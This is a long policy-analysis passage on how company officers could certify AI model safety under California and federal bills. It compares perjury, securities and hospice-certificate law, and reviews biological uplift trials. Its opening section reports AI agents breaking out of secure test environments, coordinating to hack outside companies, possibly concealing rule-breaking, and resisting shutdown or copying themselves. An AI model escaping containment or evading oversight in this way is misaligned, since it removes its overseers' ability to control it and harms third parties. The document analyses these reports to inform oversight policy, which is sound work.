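Experts disagree about whether loss of control can happen, partly because they define it differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda drawn up by AI scientists from several countries, uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". That includes people gradually handing over control as well as systems actively undermining it. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly uses a lower bar, defining loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

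The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be. According to Computer Weekly, the report concluded that AI systems could not yet cause it, and that there was too little evidence to say when they might.

The evidence changed five months later, when *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after communicating and working together.

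The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's findings on the Hugging Face attack. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned about three conditions occurring together: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. In this incident, all three came together in a real system. But the panel offered two readings of what went wrong. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

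So the experts can agree on nearly every fact of the incident and still disagree about the harm. Those who accept the cybersecurity reading see a lapse with a known remedy, while those who accept the graver reading see a small early case of something that better models will do more successfully. Whether the attack was a loss of control also depends on the definition. It probably wasn't one under the *Singapore Consensus* definition, since people stopped it, but it may well have been one under the UN panel's definition while it lasted. An officer certifying a model that August could honestly have given either answer.

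In Stirling's terms, breakouts from test environments have moved out of ignorance. They happen, people know roughly what they look like, and someone may eventually be able to estimate how often they occur. The severe scenarios are still close to ignorance, because nobody has seen one or can list all the ways it might unfold. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests studying them through their precursors. Researchers can test whether a model is able to copy itself or resist shutdown, and how often and why it uses such abilities. There is already evidence that current models use them in a limited way in certain scenarios. These tests are useful, but experts disagree mainly about how the behavior they measure could lead to a catastrophe, and more results may not reduce that disagreement. People could also lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, and testing the model would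 not reveal that decision.

### How much models help with biological weapons

The harm from biological weapons is fairly easy to describe, but people disagree about a model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could already do with a search engine.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose 77 people who could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The graders did not know who had used AI.

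Four people in the AI group finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). However, the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The result is therefore compatible with AI lowering a novice's chance of success and with AI more than doubling it. So few people in either group finished that the trial would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the odds.

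The effect was far larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range of 2.6 to 6.9. Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. But the study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, switching between having AI and not having it, while 47 others with technical training did the programming tasks.

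These two results do not contradict each other, since answering a question about an experiment is different from doing the experiment. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also points out that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial of novices could miss the people whose uplift matters most.

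*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examines the laboratory trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and makes its result harder to interpret. On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at the planning stage, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. That suggested that the hands-on work was the main obstacle for beginners. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had taken a workable plan into their last attempt, which raises the success rate from 21 percent to 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial may therefore be a sound guide to the models of mid-2025 but not to those an officer would be certifying now.

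Researchers also disagree about what to compare a model with. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) criticize existing studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift for differing in whom they call a non-expert, what those people may use without the model, how experts score the results and how large an effect must be to count. In their own study for Amazon, non-experts wrote attack plans with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, although the model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in the other fields too. A grader who looked only at the instructions would therefore have judged the model more dangerous than one who compared the two groups'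 plans.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with a different baseline. Beam's developer compared novices who used Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing model, and found that the Beam group's plans scored lower. The difference was not statistically significant, and the developer treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. This baseline is reasonable for estimating what releasing Beam would change. But if every company measures its model against the last one released, each can find almost no uplift while the total keeps growing. The California Legislature had guarded against this in SB 1047, at least for the largest models. The bill's exception for publicly available information did not extend to information that people could get only from another covered model.

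This kind of disagreement remains even when the outcome is precisely defined. In July 2025, the draft of California's law set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The final law lowered the number of people to 50. With either threshold, an officer would know exactly what to count, but not how likely the event is or whether a model would have contributed to it.

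A survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, shows how much room that leaves for disagreement. They asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. If every such outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, the lower figure would mean 5 expected deaths and the higher one 1,000. Stirling called this uncertainty, and the legislators' precision about deaths and dollars helps little here.

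### Measuring emotional dependence and delusions

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. This problem has already come up in biology studies. AI models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and people took those scores as a sign that models would help beginners in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that the scores were misleading partly because experts wrote the questions, in technical language that a beginner would not know how to use. The scores were accurate, but they didn't measure how much a model would help a beginner. In biology, at least, researchers can check a written test against what people manage to do at a laboratory bench. It is harder to say what a measure of emotional dependence could be checked against.

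OpenAI published the best-known figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

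The company warned that small differences in method could change such figures a lot, because the conversations are so rare. For example, a screening tool that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would flag about 800,000 people by mistake across 800 million users, which is more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. Even a perfect count would only measure signs in conversations. It would not show how many of these people had an illness, or whether ChatGPT had caused a delusion, made it worse or had no effect on it.

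OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether its models had replied well in such conversations. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies at random, two of them would agree half the time, and 75 percent would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80 percent of the replies at random, they would agree 68 percent of the time, and 75 percent would be a poor result. Either way, an inspector who hired one clinician to check an officer's claim might get a different answer from another.

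Even a randomized trial can leave the cause of a harm unclear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness could equally have led people to use the chatbot more. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial also could not show how they would have fared without it.

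In this trial, personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. An officer could cite the trial to certify that encouraging personal conversations is good for users, and a critic could cite it to call the practice harmful. They would disagree only about whether to measure loneliness or dependence.

This is also a case of ambiguity, although the events are common enough to count. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening might meet any questionnaire's threshold for dependence, but he and his daughter might disagree about whether the habit harms him.

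### Whether a certificate needs consensus

Opponents of AI regulation often say there is too little evidence to justify it. Governor Newsom partly agreed when he vetoed SB 1047. The Assembly committee quotes him as accepting that California could not wait for a catastrophe but wanting rules based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Applied to certificates, this argument becomes Ng's objection that an officer cannot truthfully sign until the experts agree.

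AI companies have already had to make decisions without that agreement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show their new models crossing a danger threshold, so they added stronger safeguards. An officer could honestly sign a statement like that, and an inspector could check whether the safeguards were in place. The same officer could not honestly have claimed the exemption in SB 1047's early draft, which required ruling out such a capability.

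The way a harm is ill defined affects which remedies can work. When a law leaves its list of harms open, scientific consensus would not help, because experts could agree about everything and the officer would still not know which harms to cover. With emotional dependence, more data will not help much while people disagree about how to measure it, but a legislature could choose a measure. If a law named a questionnaire and a passing score, two inspectors would usually reach the same result. However, they would only be confirming a score, and people could still dispute whether it had anything to do with harm.

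Loss of control is the hardest case for certifying the state of the world. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face can show that the harm is less hypothetical than skeptics thought, but a year without incidents would not rule it out. An officer can truthfully report which precursors the company tested for and what it found, but experts will still disagree about what the results imply for the next model.

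Disputes about magnitude are easier to handle, because the experts' estimates may all point to the same decision, as in the Hand formula example, and can also come closer together. Before the laboratory trial's results came out, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. When the forecasters learned that the figure was about 5 percent, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of estimates became much narrower. Some of this may be conformity, since the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. They were also still worried about AI. In the same survey, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7 percent when they considered an imaginary repeat of the trial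 in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

That kind of progress is slow and goes out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomized controlled trial), written by a co-author of the laboratory trial, recommends running a new one about every six months, because careful long-term studies do not fit the companies' release schedules. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside the laboratory. The laboratory trial took eight weeks just to run, so an officer signing within SB 1047's 30 days would usually rely on a trial of an earlier model.

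## What a sworn statement asserts and when it is false

An officer who has to sign before the evidence is in will sometimes sign a statement that turns out to be false. During the debate over SB 1047, critics warned that such an officer could go to prison. Supporters replied that perjury law punishes lies, not mistakes. The supporters were closer to the truth, but they left out a provision that matters when people swear to something that isn't known.

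### The elements of perjury

Under the State of California's *Penal Code section 118*, a prosecutor in a perjury case has to prove that:

- the defendant made a statement under oath, or under penalty of perjury where state law allows it;
- the statement was false;
- it was material, meaning roughly that it could have affected the outcome;
- the defendant knew it was false;
- the defendant made it willfully.

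The section applies wherever the person signs, so it would also cover an officer in Seattle or London who certified a model to California. A court can't convict if the only proof of falsity is the contrary testimony of one person other than the defendant. If an officer swore that a model gave no meaningful help to someone making a weapon, one company scientist's testimony that it did would not be enough to convict. The scientist's test records might supply the remaining proof, because the section accepts indirect evidence.

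### Whether a wrong prediction could mean prison

The startup accelerator Y Combinator claimed that the perjury clause in SB 1047 could send developers to jail just for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. The bill's author, Wiener (2024), called this a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return or a driver's license application, so good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance would not count.

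Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) took the same view. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. In practice the penalty mostly impresses on people that they need to tell the truth. Brookings acknowledged a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause. By then the legislature had replaced the clause with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government, and Brookings thought the change might not make much difference.

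The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI companies and opposed the bill, made a more careful argument than Y Combinator's. It conceded that Wiener was generally correct about perjury, but objected that officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise statements, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause. They would have to decide which risks to include and might face charges for omitting a severe but unlikely one. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which additional disclosure, past a certain level, was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

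Section 118 contradicts Y Combinator's claim. An officer who fails to foresee a misuse, or who leaves a risk off the list because it never came to mind, has not stated anything he or she knows to be false. The prediction about padding is more plausible, since a nervous signer loses nothing by adding another risk.

### Swearing to what nobody knows

Section 125 of the *California Code, Penal Code* makes "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" equivalent to a statement that one knows to be false. Without this rule, a witness could safely swear to anything he had deliberately avoided checking. Neither Wiener's letter nor the Brookings analysis mentions the section.

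Section 125 is awkward for a certificate about a disputed harm. Suppose an officer swears that a model poses no unreasonable risk, knowing that qualified experts disagree. The officer may believe the statement but can hardly claim to know it is true, and the statement is unqualified. Read alone, section 125 treats that officer like someone who swears to a statement they know is false.

California's courts have not read it alone. Fourt (1959), in *People v. Bass*, upheld Ralph Bass's perjury conviction. At his trial for possessing narcotics, Bass had testified that a Dr. McCowan gave him the drugs and a prescription on November 2, after an operation on his finger earlier that day. McCowan had never met Bass before the case and had not written the prescription. A different doctor had treated the finger, and the operation was in August.

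Bass argued that he had not knowingly sworn to anything false, because he had been intoxicated and had relied on what the prescription form said. Fourt, a California appeals judge, answered that Bass had at least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which might well be perjury. But Fourt also wrote that section 125 must be read together with section 118, and he distinguished Bass from someone who made an honest mistake or "justifiably believed" what he said.

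So an officer with good grounds for a belief is probably safe, and one who swears without looking at the evidence is not. The case is less helpful for an officer who studied the evidence and was overconfident, because Fourt thought Bass meant to deceive the court and mentioned recklessness only as a fallback. Bass could also have found out which doctor had treated him, whereas nobody can yet look up whether a model's risk is unreasonable. A court might decide that a justified belief is enough to swear on, or that an officer who has only a belief should say so.

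Wiener's answer therefore depends on how the officer presents the prediction. A wrong prediction is not perjury if the officer presents it as a prediction, but it could be if the officer presents it as a known fact without good grounds. A few qualifying words would usually remove this danger, although the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 did not allow them in the certification of compliance itself.

Section 125, taken literally, might make it perjury to swear to something true without knowing that it is true. But section 118 refers to "proof of falsity", which suggests that the statement still has to be untrue. If so, the experts' disagreement would make it easy for a prosecutor to show that the officer did not know the model was safe, but very hard to show that the model was unsafe.

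### When an opinion is false

The obvious precaution is to begin the certificate with "I believe". Most rulings on what those words change come from civil cases, but the reasoning applies fairly well to criminal ones.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing home residents, stated that it believed its contracts were lawful in a filing that federal law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. The law allowed the funds to recover for an untrue statement of material fact or a misleading omission without proving intent to deceive. They accepted that Omnicare had been sincere, but argued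 that it was liable if its opinion was wrong.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, disagreed. Saying "the coffee is hot" expresses a certainty that "I think the coffee is hot" does not. If the coffee is cold, the person who said "I think" has still told the truth about what he thought. A statement of opinion is untrue if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, or if the statement includes a false supporting fact. In Kagan's example, a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. Even if her belief is sincere, her statement is untrue if the televisions don't use such a technology.

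The Court also held that a sincere opinion can mislead by omission, because people who read a formal filing expect its opinions to rest on some inquiry. If a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, but never asked a lawyer or was told the opposite by one, it misleads readers about the basis for its belief. One of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a contract carried a "heightened risk" of breaking the kickback laws. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether Omnicare had omitted facts of this kind.

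But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. According to a passage quoted in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*, it can protect itself by disclosing the basis of the opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion is.

By the same reasoning, an officer who writes "we believe this model poses no unreasonable risk" implies that somebody tested the model and that the results broadly supported the belief, and an investigator can check both. One bad test result among twenty good ones probably wouldn't make the statement misleading, but a warning from the whole testing team probably would. Cases between those two are open to argument. Chambers' *Statements of Opinion in US Law* reports that courts have struggled to apply *Omnicare* consistently and have let some lawsuits proceed on little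 more than contrary facts.

In a footnote, Kagan considered an executive who makes a claim about her televisions that she thinks is false but that happens to be true. She would not be liable under the securities law. If a court applied that rule to AI, an officer who privately thought a model was dangerous could avoid liability unless someone proved that it was, so the case would again depend on the disputed science. A criminal court might be stricter, since an officer who swears "I believe" has sworn that she holds the belief.

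### Doctors who disagree about a prognosis

American law already has a certificate that records an expert's forecast. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, pays for hospice care only if a physician certifies that the patient is terminally ill, meaning expected to live six months or less if the illness runs its normal course. Other physicians can disagree about the same chart. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government owes a penalty and three times the damages, so courts have had to decide whether such disagreement makes the certificate false.

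*United States v. Aseracare, Inc* (Carnes, 2019) concerned a company that ran about 60 hospices in 19 states. Former employees accused it of billing for patients who weren't dying, and the government took up the case. The government identified about 2,180 patients for whom the company had billed continuously for at least a year. Its physician reviewed 223 of them and concluded that 123 had been ineligible. The government did not allege that anyone had forged records, invented patients or misled the certifying doctors. The jury had to decide whose reading of the charts was better, and it found for the government on 104 of the 123 patients, according to Hogan Lovells' *AseraCare decision*.

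The trial judge then decided that the jury had used the wrong test, and ruled for the company. Carnes, an appeals judge, agreed that the test was wrong, since a clinical judgment is not false merely because another reasonable doctor disagrees with it. The government could prove falsity by showing that the certifying doctor had never looked at the patient's records, had not believed the prognosis, or had reached a prognosis that no reasonable doctor could have reached. Former employees had described doctors who rubber-stamped the certificates, so the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider all the evidence.

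Six months later another federal appeals court took the opposite view of a similar dispute. Four former employees had sued a New Jersey hospice company. Their expert examined the records of 47 patients and found that the documents did not support 35 percent of the certifications. The company's expert replied that a reasonable doctor could have made every one of them. The trial judge ruled for the company, reasoning that a difference of opinion could not make a claim false.

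*Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives* (Greenaway, 2020) reversed that decision for two reasons. First, the trial judge had confused whether a claim was false with whether anyone knew it was false, which the Act treats as separate questions. Honest doctors don't need a narrow definition of falsity to protect them, because the Act already requires proof of knowledge. Second, Medicare's rules require clinical documents that support the prognosis. A claim without that support breaks the conditions for payment whatever the doctor believed, and a jury can weigh a second doctor's opinion of the documents as evidence.

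Dinsmore's *Two Circuits Hold the FCA Does Not Require "Objective Falsity"* (2020) reports that a third appeals court also overturned a defense victory that month. The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in February 2021, according to Lathrop Gage (2021), so the conflict remains.

An honest and careful doctor should win under either approach, but at different stages. Under *AseraCare*, the case ends once it is clear that the experts merely disagree. Under *Care Alternatives*, a jury may find the certificate false, but the doctor is protected if he or she didn't know it was. If courts followed *Care Alternatives* for AI certificates, one respected dissenter could be enough for a jury to decide whether a certificate was true, and the officer's defense would depend on emails and test records. Under either approach, the deciding evidence is mostly about whether the signer looked at the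 material, believed the conclusion and had support for it.

Hospice certificates are easier to police than AI certificates would be, because prognoses can be compared with how long patients actually live. One patient who outlives a prognosis proves little, but if a hospice certifies thousands of patients and a large share are still alive a year later, its certificates are suspect. The government used much the same reasoning to choose its patients in *AseraCare*. An AI company releases a few models a year and would be certifying the absence of events that should almost never happen, so a careless officer could easily go a whole career without a visible mistake.

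### Whether a vague standard is an excuse

An officer might also argue that nobody can knowingly violate a standard as vague as "unreasonable risk". In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), another False Claims Act case, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument. Government health programs often capped drug payments at a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The SuperValu and Safeway chains gave discounts to many customers but reported their higher retail prices. Whistleblowers alleged that the companies understood that the discounted prices were the usual ones.

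An appeals court had held that the companies' understanding didn't matter as long as a reasonable person could have read the phrase in their favor. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that scienter, the state of mind the law requires before it punishes a false statement, depends on what the companies actually thought when they submitted their claims. A reading their lawyers devised afterward could not help them. A company could also be liable if it was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims were false and submitted them anyway.

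This helps an honest signer. An officer who settles on a sensible reading of "unreasonable risk", writes it down and applies it has good evidence of good faith, even if a court later prefers another reading. An expert's more lenient reading can't protect an officer whose messages show that he thought the model failed the standard. The Supreme Court ruled only on scienter, though, so whoever sued the officer would still have to prove that the certificate was false.

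### The false-statement rules in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

Lawmakers since SB 1047 have mostly preferred civil penalties. California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars the largest developers from making such statements about whether they have carried out and complied with their own safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An investigator can check most statements about a framework against the company's records. The largest developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

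Neither ban requires proof that the developer knew the statement was false, so both can reach a company that was sincere but careless.

That company would probably escape liability under the July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only the report that a developer must publish with each new model, and prohibits "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in it. It repeats California's good-faith exception, which adds little, since a developer who knows that a statement is inaccurate is hardly acting in good faith. In other respects the bill is tougher. An inaccuracy doesn't have to be material, state attorneys general who opt in can sue alongside the U.S. Attorney General, and each day that a violation continues counts separately. A false report left online for 30 days could in principle cost $30 million.

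The bill would require only honesty about catastrophic risk, but it would require accuracy about facts a company can look up. Large developers would have to register their names, addresses and major owners, and would owe $10,000 a day for false information whether or not they knew it was false.

### One certificate in three wordings

Suppose a law requires an officer to swear that a new model does not help novices make biological weapons to an unreasonable degree. Her company has run one trial. Of 40 novices who used the model, 4 completed a laboratory task, against 3 of 40 who did not use it. Four outside biologists review the results. Three find them reassuring, and the fourth writes that the trial was too small to show anything. The officer reads everything, decides that the release is justified, and could swear to any of these statements:

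| Wording | What would make it false | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "The model poses no unreasonable risk." | The model posed an unreasonable risk when she signed. | That it did, and that she knew this or, under section 125, did not know her statement to be true. |
| "To my knowledge, after reasonable inquiry, it poses none." | She believed there was such a risk, or had made no reasonable inquiry. | What she believed, or that she knew her inquiry fell short. |
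| "I conclude this from the following tests and assumptions." | She did not hold the conclusion, or described the tests wrongly. | That she disbelieved the conclusion, or knew the description was wrong. |

"The model poses no unreasonable risk" is the strongest promise, but it may be the safest for a dishonest officer to sign. A prosecutor could easily show that she didn't know it to be true, because the fourth biologist's letter is in her files. But he would also have to convince a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the risk was too great, while three biologists testified that it wasn't. A scrupulous officer might refuse to sign because she knows the statement overstates what the trial found. The public would then get this certificate mainly from companies with less scrupulous officers.

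The second wording, "to my knowledge, after reasonable inquiry", resembles the certificates that officers already sign in finance. The officer swears to what she knows, so a prosecutor could disprove her statement with ordinary evidence, such as an email in which she agreed with a colleague that the model was dangerous. Without "after reasonable inquiry", she would have a reason not to ask about the risks. Experts could still disagree about whether one trial of 80 people was a reasonable inquiry, but they could settle some of that disagreement by checking how large the trial needed to be and what other companies do.

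If the officer instead lists her tests and assumptions, an inspector can compare the list of tests with the company's logs. If she writes that she assumed nobody would steal the model, she is swearing that her conclusion depends on that assumption, not that the assumption is true. Disclosing both would also protect her from the charge, under *Omnicare*, that she hid the basis of her opinion.

This wording has two weaknesses. First, Section 118 punishes false statements but has no equivalent of the securities rule against misleading omissions. An officer could list three reassuring tests, leave out an alarming one, and perhaps commit no perjury, unless the law also made her swear that the list was complete. Second, the evidence she lists may be weak. She could truthfully swear that she reached her conclusion after one afternoon of testing. But anyone who reads the certificate could then see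 how weak the evidence is, which they could not do if it said only that the model is safe.

Under all three wordings, then, a prosecutor can realistically win only by proving what the officer believed or what the company did to find out. The oath is mainly a test of belief and inquiry, even when it is worded as a claim about the model. It has some value before anyone goes to court, because an officer who could go to prison for what she knew has a personal reason to ask for the test results, read the dissenting letter and record why she disagreed with it. But it does not help her find out whether the fourth biologist was right.

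## Sworn and signed compliance statements in other fields

Officers in other industries sign certificates about safety and honesty, and some have done so for decades. Their experience with company accounts, computer security, cars, aircraft and food ingredients suggests when people can detect a false certificate.

### Company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

When Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002, their former leaders said they had not known about the false accounting. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), which makes that defense harder to use. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each make two certifications with every annual and quarterly report.

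Under section 302, the officer states that he or she has read the report and that, to the officer's knowledge, it contains no materially false statement and presents the company's finances fairly. The officer also takes responsibility for internal controls, the routines that keep the accounts accurate, and must have recently evaluated them and told the auditors about any serious weakness and any fraud by managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, enforces section 302 through civil cases.

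Section 906, which carries the prison sentences, requires the officers to certify that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's condition. The required wording includes no reference to the officer's knowledge, but the penalty depends on it. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

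The U.S. Code gives section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the heading "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but the penalties apply only to officers who do certify. In *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, Biden (2003) told the Senate that the Justice Department believed it could use other criminal laws against executives who failed to file.

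Company accounts contain estimates that accountants can disagree about, such as how many borrowers will default. But detailed accounting rules govern how a company makes and discloses these estimates, and an outside auditor examines the books. The person signing the report therefore has a definite standard to check it against.

In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Richard Scrushy on every count. He was the first chief executive tried for a false certification. Scrushy had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama that overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five of the company's former chief financial officers, who testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him and were blaming him to get shorter sentences.

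In that case, the prosecution failed to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, although it had five insiders as witnesses. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Criminal cases over false certifications have remained rare, and most enforcement is through the SEC's civil cases.

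Economists have also asked whether the signatures made investors trust the accounts more. They had a natural test in the summer of 2002, when the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 of the largest companies to swear to their recent reports by August 14. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the stock market hardly reacted. But Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that the shares of 42 banking companies rose by more than the market would explain when their chief executives certified their reports, while those of nonfinancial companies did not.

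Hirtle's explanation was that outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they learn more from a signature. AI companies are at least as hard to judge from outside, which favors certificates. But government examiners already inspected the banks, so a bank executive who lied took a bigger risk than the head of a company that nobody inspects.

### New York's annual cybersecurity certificate

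The New York State Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. Since 2017 its cybersecurity rule, Part 500, has required them to certify their compliance every year. In November 2023, the department's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* amended the rule and changed what a company has to sign.

The original form required a company to state that its cybersecurity program complied with the rule, so a company that had missed one minor requirement could not honestly sign it. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that a company now files one of two documents by April 15. It can certify that it "materially" complied during the previous calendar year, which allows for minor lapses, or it can acknowledge that it did not comply. An acknowledgment must list the sections of the rule that the company failed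 to meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that they are fixed.

A company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign the certification. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for insurance agencies, notes that most member agencies have no such officer, so the senior person responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. An owner who does both jobs signs in both spaces. For five years, the company must keep the documents that support its filing.

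Parts of the standard are vague because a company must base its program on its own risk assessment. But many requirements are specific enough for an inspector to check quickly. For example, a company must require proof of identity beyond a password when people log in, and must report certain security incidents within 72 hours.

The department has acted against companies that certified their compliance improperly. In 2020 an intruder got into a mailbox holding several years of customers' personal data at EyeMed, a vision insurance administrator. The department found that nine employees had shared the mailbox's login, that opening it required only a password, and that EyeMed had never done an adequate risk assessment. It concluded that four years of EyeMed's certificates had been improper, and the company paid $4.5 million in 2022. National Securities, a brokerage, had paid $3 million in 2021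 after certifying its compliance for 2019 without fully introducing the second proof of identity.

Neither company went to trial, so no court has tested the certificates in these cases. The department only had to check whether the mailbox required a second proof of identity, without judging what anyone believed or settling a scientific dispute. But it learned of these failures after break-ins. A company that skips the same precautions and is never hacked can keep filing false certificates until an inspector happens to look.

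The acknowledgment lets an officer who has doubts file a truthful document instead of refusing to sign or pretending to be sure. SB 1047 did not offer that option. Some companies will still be tempted to certify because admitting a failure may prompt an inspection, but the consequences are worse if the department later finds that failure behind a false certificate.

### Cars and the reasonable-care clause

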